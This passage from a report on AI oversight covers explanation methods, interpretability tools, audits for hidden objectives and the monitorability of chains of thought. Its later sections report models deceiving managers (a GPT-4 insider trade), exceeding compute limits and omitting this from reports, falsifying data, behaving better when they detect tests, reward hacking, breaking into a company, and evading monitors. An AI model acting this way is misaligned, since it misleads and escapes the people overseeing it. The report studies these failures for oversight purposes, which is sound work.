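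Participants' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only for the video, where accuracy rose from 31 percent for "unconfident" answers to 60 percent for "very confident" ones. When participants were very confident about the sentence naming the next action, they were right 21 percent of the time, though this figure is based on just 48 answers. They rated their understanding of the sentence at 3.50 out of 5 and of the video at 3.56, though their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. A supervisor's judgment that an explanation is clear is therefore little evidence that the supervisor understands the agent.

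The study has clear limits. Ms. Pac-Man is a simple game, the participants had no stake in the outcome beyond a £5 payment, and some said the survey or the explanations confused them. A professional with weeks of practice might do better, though Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies with different designs in which people also performed poorly while feeling confident. A trading firm could run the same test on its own staff by training one agent to sell at low cost, another to sell fast and a third to sell unnoticed, then checking whether supervisors could tell them apart. Whether explanations improve approval decisions is a separate question.

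### Teams of agents and lessons about a policy

A strategy may also involve several agents, each of which sees only its own surroundings. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) presents software that explains the behavior of such teams in simulation, such as robots that rescue victims and fight fires. The software uses logs of the tasks each robot completed to draw a diagram, with arrows showing which tasks had to come before others. It also answers questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it and what they do next. If the logs show that task A comes before task C but not whether task B does, the software answers that A must come before C and that B may have to.

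In a study of 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with summaries based on these diagrams, compared with 3.1 with an older kind of summary. They rated the new summaries higher only for completeness, so their ratings were again a poor guide to how well they did. In another study of 21 people, participants made more correct predictions with the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions than with the older method, and they rated these answers higher on every measure.

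The comparison somewhat favored the researchers' method. No method for such teams existed, so Boggess and colleagues adapted one designed for single agents, which showed each robot separately and left users to work out how the robots cooperated. The participants, recruited through university mailing lists, also saw small worlds with few tasks. In a larger simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the software could not establish the order of events, and all 153 conditions in its answer began with "may". The robots shared a goal and the researchers had all their logs, whereas a trading firm or an army does not have its opponents' logs.

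A developer can try to teach people the policy instead of giving them a better explanation. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, borrowed a technique from mathematics lessons, where pupils find and correct mistakes in a worked solution. The 39 participants watched two simulated robots navigate small grids, one delivering a package and the other sometimes using a skateboard. They then answered practice questions and received corrections. One group only predicted the robot's route, another also explained its predictions, and the third corrected a wrong route and explained the error.

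The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly on a test right after the lesson or on a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the group that only predicted got slightly worse. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. Only 30 people returned for the second test, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants who reasoned about the robot's costs and rewards did better than most of the others, but this may only be because people who learn such tasks easily tend to reason that way.

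### Simulated air combat

Air combat is a harder test for these methods, because a pilot has seconds to act and the opponent responds to every move. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) reviews explanation methods for teams of agents and adapts several of them to simulated air combat. SUPSI, the Swiss university behind the research, says a single intelligent system manages an entire fleet of aircraft in this setting. Selmonaj and colleagues hope the explanations will help with planning and with training military personnel. Their abstract mentions no test with pilots or other users.

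Other researchers have used reward decomposition. *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* shows in two use cases how the method could help experts and non-experts evaluate and debug an agent. In *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat*, Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2024) extend it from single decisions to whole tactical regions and show which part of the reward dominates in each. They wanted to know why an earlier agent, playing against itself from a symmetrical start, had done well in some regions and badly in others. To make the explanations clearer, they reduced the simulation from three dimensions to two and gave the agent fewer actions, so the explanations describe a simpler agent than the one whose uneven results they wanted to understand.

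Saldiran and colleagues cite user studies in which reward decomposition helped people understand agents in simple games, but they list no test with pilots among their own contributions. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat* concludes that its reward comparisons enhance transparency and trust, but its evidence is the agent's success rate and reward charts, which don't measure what a person understood. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. Researchers could adapt the Ms. Pac-Man test by training simulated aircraft to pursue different goals, such as protecting a wingman or winning quickly regardless of losses, and asking pilots to identify each goal from the explanations.

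## Reading a strategy from a system's internal representations

Saliency maps and surrogate trees describe a network through its inputs and actions. Researchers can also examine what the network computes in between by recording its activations, the numbers each layer passes to later layers. A concept vector is a direction in these activations that represents one idea the network uses. To measure how strongly the idea is present, researchers multiply each activation by the matching entry of the vector and add up the results. This sum is usually written v·z, where v is the vector and z the activations.

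The simplest way to find such a direction is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from the activations alone. To build a probe for an exposed king, researchers label thousands of chess positions and record the activations z for each. They fit weights w so that w·z is high for exposed kings and low for safe ones. If the probe also works on new positions, the layer contains information about exposed kings, and w can serve as the concept vector. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) used probes to recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself and had never seen a human game.

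A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information. To test this, researchers have to change the network's activations along w and see whether its moves change. Probes also find only concepts that somebody has labeled, so they would miss any unfamiliar idea behind a choice like AlphaGo's move 37.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; first version 2023) describes a search for such unfamiliar ideas. Schut and colleagues call everything people know about chess H and everything the machine knows M. Probes for human concepts explore the overlap, M ∩ H, but Schut and colleagues wanted M − H, the machine's knowledge that people do not share.

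To decide which layers to search, they compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on grandmasters' games, counting the independent directions in each set (the rank of the matrix of activations). In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which helps to choose the move, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The count is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and some of the difference may arise because AlphaZero trained on games like its own, but the comparison was enough to direct the search to those two layers.

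Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero looks ahead before it moves, so for every position there is a line of play that it preferred and others that it considered and rejected. To find concepts, the researchers compared these lines. If a plan rests on a concept, the concept should be more strongly present along the preferred line. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t up to T.

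Here zₜ⁺ stands for the activations at step t of the preferred line, zₜ⁻ for those at the same step of a rejected line, and T for the line's length. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Making it small forces most entries to zero, so the concept involves only a few of the layer's units and leaves out irrelevant ones. Such a search also needs a condition that excludes the zero vector, which would satisfy every inequality.

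Suppose a layer had just three units. At one step, their activations are 2, 5 and 1 on the preferred line and 2, 1 and 3 on the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) separates the two lines, giving 5 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected one. The vector (1, 1, −1) also separates them, giving 6 and 0, but its L1 norm is 3 instead of 1, so the search returns the first vector.

Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality, because the preferred line should contain less of the concept. They skipped pairs of lines that the program had rated about equally, since it might have chosen between them arbitrarily. They also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off a few moves later. Each comparison added inequalities, which made the vector less likely to reflect noise or mix several ideas.

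### Filtering the candidates

This procedure produces many vectors, most of which are useless to a human player. Some represent ideas every player knows, and others apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues began with positions likely to be difficult. They compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger side can expect to score about 61 percent, and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move.

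They then tested whether they could teach a concept to another network. For each vector, they collected prototypes, positions where the preferred line again contains more of the concept than a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Choosing students this way eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

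Students trained on prototypes learned faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played such positions at a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary training. But the prototypes also improved its play in random positions more than training on random positions did. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the prototypes being unusually instructive examples rather than from the specific concept.

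The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from k basic directions found in human games, then from k basic directions found in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢᴴ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᴬ‖²,

where uᵢᴴ are the human directions, uᵢᴬ are AlphaZero's, and β and γ are the weights that give the closest fit. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1 percent of the concepts, so fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters.

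A high score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. A human player may still have had the idea before, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty of a chess concept is partly a matter of judgement.

### Four grandmasters

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 so that it can regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

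The method produces a vector and a set of examples but no explanation in words, so the researchers taught the concepts through examples. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each three or four concepts. The grandmasters first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

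| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, but that standard error looks too small. Given the number of rises and falls, the usual formula gives at least 0.3, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. The gain is still unlikely to be luck alone, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it would be if the published standard error were right.

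The experiment also had no control group. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, the grandmasters may simply have started looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. A second group that studied equally surprising lines from unrelated concepts would have helped separate this effect from learning the concepts being taught. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

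Another puzzle suggests what the grandmasters may have learned. One of them developed his bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens the black king, although the detour appears to waste time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better. The same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing a queen, so the new part was combining them. This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

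To interpret the concept, the researchers graphed its links to concepts that people had already labelled. The concept was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give some idea of what the concept is about, but nobody could work out from them that the bishop belongs on g5.

### Why the result may not carry over

This study was easier to do in chess than it would be in markets, war or political campaigns. A chess program can calculate whether Qc1 keeps the advantage, but a fund cannot replay a trading day to see what a different order would have earned. A pricing concept may also stop working as soon as a rival updates its software, while the rules of chess stay the same.

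The pupils were also among the top 0.004 percent of internationally ranked players. The researchers chose them because they expected that only people at the limits of human knowledge could absorb the concepts, and they add that other people might need to learn differently. A regulator or a campaign manager may be much further from the system's level than a world champion is from AlphaZero's, and a new kind of strategy may have no human experts.

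The test also rewarded the grandmasters for agreeing with AlphaZero, whereas an overseer has to notice when the system is wrong. A student of KataGo could have learned to choose the same moves as the program and still not have seen that it was about to lose a large ring of stones. A test for overseers would include positions where the program's plan fails, and the pupils would have to identify them.

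Finally, the method needs the network's activations and a record of the plans the system rejected. AlphaZero's search produced this record automatically. A policy that picks its action in a single step does not produce one, although developers could create it by running alternative actions in a simulator. Schut and colleagues suggest that their approach could serve as a framework for other systems, but they did not test it on any.

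### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Language models raise a further difficulty, because a model appears to use far more concepts than a layer has units. Each unit therefore takes part in many concepts, and looking at units one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the concepts. It turns a layer's activations z into a much longer list of numbers f, called features, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

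f = max(0, Wz + b)
ẑ = Df + c.

Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the constants b and c so as to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations ẑ. The second penalizes using many features at once, so only a few are active for any piece of text, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Each column of D is a candidate concept vector. To name a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most. If those passages all describe a competitor lowering its price, the researchers might call the feature "rival undercuts". The name is a guess, and the feature may also respond to passages that nobody read. The difference between z and ẑ contains information that no feature captures and that may matter for the decision.

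An attribution graph shows how features led to one output. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable imitation built from features, then run it on a single prompt. They hold fixed how much the model draws on each earlier word, so that one feature's influence on a later one is its activation multiplied by a weight. If "rival undercuts" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a later feature, "retaliate", it contributes 2 to that feature. The researchers work backwards from the output, adding up these contributions and drawing the largest as arrows.

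For a pricing agent, the graph might run from a rival's price of 1.60, through the features "rival undercuts" and "retaliate", to the agent's new price of 1.50. An overseer could learn from this that the cut was a punishment. But the graph covers only one decision, and a different chain of features may produce the next one. It also describes the imitation, which can differ from the original model just as a surrogate tree can. The researchers therefore need to suppress "retaliate" in the original model and check whether the agent still cuts its price.

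### Words that a model has not written

In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. The tool uses activations from the middle of a model's computation to list words the model is disposed to say, either immediately or later. These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

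At every word or piece of a word, a language model maintains a list of numbers h, which each layer reads and updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix U converts h into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next. Applying U directly to an earlier layer works poorly, because the numbers there are in a different form. The Jacobian lens first translates them with a matrix J:

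J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer
lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J·h)).

The derivative measures how much a small change in h at the earlier layer changes h at the final layer, at the same place in the text or later. J is the average of this derivative over 1,000 sample texts, so it reflects what the activations generally lead the model to say rather than their effect in one particular text. The function norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

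To test the lens, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". This showed that the direction helped cause the answer, which a probe alone could not have established.

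In another test, the model copied a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers, although the model wrote only the sentence. The example is simple, but it shows that the lens can pick up intermediate steps that the model leaves out of its text. Such steps might be missing from a chain of thought too.

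The directions that the lens finds account for only a small part of the activations. The researchers call this part the J-space and define it as combinations of a few word directions, typically no more than 25. They split the vectors for various concepts into a J-space part, which made up a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. When they replaced the J-space part with another concept's, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Replacing the remainder instead, at the same strength, had this effect in only 5 percent. Anthropic reports that when the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

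In safety tests, the lens also showed words related to leverage and manipulation even when the model's answer did not mention them. It sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not shown before. This matters to overseers who rely on behavioural audits, because a system that recognises an audit may behave better during it than in use.

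A list with no suspicious words is weaker evidence. In one experiment, the model read a passage set in the past. When the researchers asked it to predict the next word, it used the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear while the model read the same passage if they asked it when the events took place. The model can therefore use information that the lens does not show. A pricing agent might respond to every price cut with a deeper one while no word for retaliation appears in the lens.

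In its basic form, the tool is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word, so it could miss an idea such as "hold the price until the rival follows". Its results for roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly unreadable. Anthropic tested the tool mainly on its own models, which outsiders cannot inspect in the same way. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so other researchers can at least try the tool.

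### Looking for planted objectives

A tool that finds suspicious words in a model is hard to evaluate if nobody knows the model's aims. Researchers address this problem with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to pursue a hidden objective and another group tries to discover it. Because the first group knows the objective, it can judge whether the second has succeeded.

The Jacobian lens found revealing words in two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One tried to get high scores from a reward model, the network that scores answers during training, by exploiting its biases. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". These words would give an auditor good reason to investigate, but they do not identify the model's objective, because a model trained to detect fraud might also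 produce "secretly" and "trick".

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a standard test. It provides 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalties, which the models do not admit to when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues also built an AI agent to audit the models and varied its tools to see which helped most. The test suits overseers because it measures how often an audit finds the hidden behaviour, which a persuasive demonstration on one chosen example does not show.

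Auditors can also compare a model with the version it came from. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces two ways to do this for a model that has gone through fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular purpose. The first needs the weights. Auditors subtract the original weight matrix from the new one and split the difference into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size:

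W_new − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Keeping only the largest pattern isolates the planted behaviour, because fine-tuning concentrates the change there. The second method doesn't need access to the weights. It amplifies the differences between the two models' scores for possible next words, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to see in the resulting text.

Such a comparison could help a retailer whose vendor has adapted an openly available language model to set prices. An auditor could obtain the original model and compare it with the vendor's version to look for an undisclosed rule. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones, because researchers usually add them in a separate round of training with a narrow purpose. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied kept prices high without any such training, so comparing two versions of their model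 might have revealed nothing. A trading policy trained from scratch has no original version to compare it with.

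## Checking a language model's stated reasons

Most overseers will never see a model's weights or activations, but they can read the reasons a language model writes down. This seems to be the easiest form of oversight. It requires no engineers, and a lawyer or an officer can question the text in ordinary language. A second model can also read thousands of these texts and flag any that look suspicious.

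Suppose a fund's language model recommends buying shares in a shipping company because freight rates are rising. The explanation is plausible if a competent analyst would find it convincing, but it is faithful only if freight rates led to the recommendation. If the cause was instead a headline that a broker had pasted into the prompt, the fund would keep checking freight rates without knowing that its trades depended on headlines.

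A faithful explanation can also describe harm that the reader fails to recognise. A pricing agent might write, "A cut would start a price war, so I will hold at 1.90." A sales manager may take this for ordinary caution, while a competition lawyer would suspect tacit collusion. The overseer therefore also needs a reader who can recognise harm in that field.

When the model wrote the text also matters. A chain of thought can help the model reach its answer, but a report to a manager comes afterwards, and training usually rewards reports that people like. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers of reasoning models, which are trained at length to think in writing, mostly reward the final answer and not the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore contain things the model has been trained to keep out of its answers, such as an intention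 to break a rule.

### Three tests of faithfulness

In the best-known test, researchers ask a model multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint that points to one of the answers. Among the cases where the hint changed the answer, they count how often the model's chain of thought mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25 percent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 percent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

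The fund could run the same test on its own model by submitting one case 50 times without the broker's headline and 50 times with it. If the model recommends buying 10 times without the headline and 40 times with it, the headline accounts for about 30 of the 40 recommendations. If only 8 of those 40 explanations mention the headline, then at least about 22 of the recommendations that depended on it came with explanations that omitted it.

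Zaman and Srivastava objected in 2026 that a model can leave out a hint without inventing a reason. A headline might prompt the model to look up freight rates, and the model might then base its recommendation on those rates. Exame reports that, for at least some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. The low percentages therefore make invented reasons look more common than they are. An overseer would still want to know about the headline, because the model would not have recommended the trade without it.

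Another test changes the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers cut a chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model did not need the missing part. If it stays the same after a mistake, the model may have ignored the text or noticed the mistake and corrected it. Paraphrasing checks whether the answer depends on the exact wording. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that models could still reach the correct answer after such cuts and mistakes.

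That result is less alarming for easy questions, which a model can answer without writing out its reasoning. According to the same paper, Parcalabescu and Frank raise a more basic objection, that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other and not how the model works inside. The test also requires access to the raw chain of thought and the ability to edit it. Even professional testers do not always have this access. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, could not see the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

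The remaining approach compares the reasons a model gives with the causes its behaviour reveals. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) does this without planted hints, by using pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions. If a model answers yes to "Is supplier A riskier than supplier B?" and, in a separate conversation, yes to "Is supplier B riskier than supplier A?", at least one answer is wrong. If it also gives a different plausible argument each time, something other than the suppliers' merits, such as a habit of saying yes, may have determined the answers. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful. An officer can adapt the test by listing the same courses of action in a different order and checking whether the recommendation and its reasons stay the same.

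Developers now combine these ideas to measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what a system is doing and catch it when it does something wrong. In the tests that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about it. The monitor may have to say whether a hint changed the answer, which steps the first model took, or whether it cheated. OpenAI then compares the monitor's judgement with the truth, using a score called g-mean²:

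g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80 percent of the bad cases and clears 90 percent of the harmless ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears none of the harmless ones. This score differs from a measure of faithfulness, because a chain of thought can leave out much of the real reasoning and still contain the one sentence that the monitor needs.

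### An insider trade and a false report

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated firm that was under pressure to improve its results. GPT-4 received an insider tip about a lucrative trade and made the trade, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It consistently hid the real reason for the trade when it reported to its manager, even though nobody had instructed it to deceive.

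GPT-4 discussed the tip in a private scratchpad that the manager did not see. Its report to the manager gave an ordinary explanation based on the market. The researchers designed this one scenario to tempt the model, so it shows that GPT-4 could deceive its manager but not how often it would do so at a real firm. Researchers have since compared models' private reasoning with their public signals in simulated crises.

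Later models also hid things from the people they reported to. In one of Apollo's 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 had a limit of 100 units of computing for an urgent task. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*, o3 raised the allocation for one part of the task to 500 units and left this out of its report.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to train such behaviour away. OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters for the task, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

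The chains of thought cast some doubt on this improvement, because the models often wrote that they were probably taking a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when researchers deleted these remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added them. The written reasoning therefore influenced what the models did, but some of the good behaviour may have depended on the belief that someone was checking. The models also sometimes misquoted the rules to justify breaking them, which a reader without the rules at hand could easily miss.

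Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its release in September 2026. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra repeated its false claims to a human in answer to some follow-up questions. Apollo had three days for testing, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra wrote in about half of the samples that it might be under evaluation. Apollo therefore does not regard the low rate as substantial evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere. The task also did not involve trading, so nobody can infer from it whether Astra would conceal an insider trade.

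The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models in its next release were slightly more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A commander who received such a report might approve a plan without learning of a problem the model had already found.

### Whether reasoning will stay readable

The case for relying on chains of thought rests partly on how language models work. In a transformer, the standard architecture, information passes up through the layers and cannot go back down. To use an intermediate result in its earlier layers, the model has to write it as text and read it back. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through the text. They expect people to be able to read that text by default, because models first learn to write from human language. Models also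 tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but future models may not.

The argument applies to some strategies better than others. Planning a complicated fraud probably takes many steps, so parts of the plan should appear in the model's written reasoning. Acting on a tip or matching a rival's price takes few steps, and a model could do either without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on a hard task, a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

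In practice, chains of thought have often been revealing. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written phrases such as "Let's hack". Chains of thought also helped investigators reconstruct how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the investigations, said the work would have been much harder without them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

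The main worry is that training will erode this advantage. If developers reward only correct answers, nothing in training keeps the model's reasoning in readable English. If they also reward reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts without changing its behavior. Even rewards for the final answer can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New architectures could also let a model do more of its reasoning in its activations, without writing it down.

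Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored, publish the results and take them into account when they train and release models. A developer might return to an earlier version if the reasoning becomes harder to read. But they don't ask developers to keep reasoning readable in every case, since training the reasoning directly might also make models safer. They also make no recommendation on whether to show chains of thought to users. Showing them would help users report problems, but it would also give companies a reason to train the text to look respectable. An overseer who demands access to the chains of thought of a vendor's model should therefore also ask whether the vendor trains on them.

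In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported on tests in which models had to solve a problem while following a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. The models still struggled to do this, which is good news because a model that can't follow such rules is unlikely to be able to disguise its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the rules in only 0.3 percent of chains of thought that were 10,000 characters long, and reinforcement learning had reduced such control in the models tested.

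Six months later, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models. Astra was also much better able to control its reasoning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), it followed the rule in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The March figure isn't directly comparable because it is for longer texts, which are harder to control.

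Most of the decline in monitorability came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. When Astra wrote more, monitors did almost as well as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol in most tests. The exceptions included health questions where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In a set of coding tasks, Astra also tended to describe a forbidden workaround as normal programming, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rule.

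OpenAI does not know why Astra gained so much control. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes in architecture were not responsible. If it is right about the pressure, developers cannot keep a model's reasoning trustworthy just by not scoring it. Control increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what researchers had found in March. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) later found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control. OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

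Some outside experts worry more about architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built Astra with looped transformers, which reuse layers so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts were less worried about Astra than about competitors, who might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

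The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the same decline in models from several companies. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one test, AISI measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved only those that would take 6 minutes or less. The same article says that Google DeepMind considers its Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than earlier versions. Tests by AISI and OpenAI show that recent models can sometimes evade monitors.

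Developers still use monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before release, and monitors its most advanced models in most settings. Its monitors read the models' actions as well as their reasoning. AISI also still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

### What an overseer can do with only the text

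Showing a monitor a model's reasoning can make it miss more violations. In a security simulation that Exame describes, AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. The monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the result. One possible explanation is that a good argument can make a bad action look reasonable. In other experiments, however, the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. AISI warns that models from the same family may have the same blind spots.

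An overseer who has no access to the model can still take some precautions:

1. Find out whether the text is the raw chain of thought, a summary of it or a report written afterwards. Ask for the raw text and a record of what the system did.
2. Judge the proposed action before reading the reasons for it, and write that judgement down.
3. List the facts in the prompt that should not have influenced the decision, such as a tip or a client's name. Check whether the text mentions them, but do not take silence as proof that they had no effect.
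4. Remove the recommendation and ask a colleague to work it out from the reasoning alone. If this is impossible, something is missing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a prompt with which another language model can rate the text's legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). That model should come from a different developer.
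5. Compare the stated reasons with the records. If the model says that it sold because there were many buyers, check how many there were, and whether it also sold on other days with as many.
6. Have someone who knows the relevant law and the people affected read the text for harm, even if every statement in it is true.
7. Ask the vendor to run the case again several times without the suspicious fact, and with the options in a different order.

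An admission of wrongdoing in the model's stated reasons is enough to stop and investigate. If they show no sign of wrongdoing, the overseer still needs other evidence before approving the strategy.

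## Giving the person who approves a strategy a real decision

Most organisations that let an AI system propose strategies also require a person to approve them. That approval means little unless the person could have refused, which depends on conditions the organisation sets.

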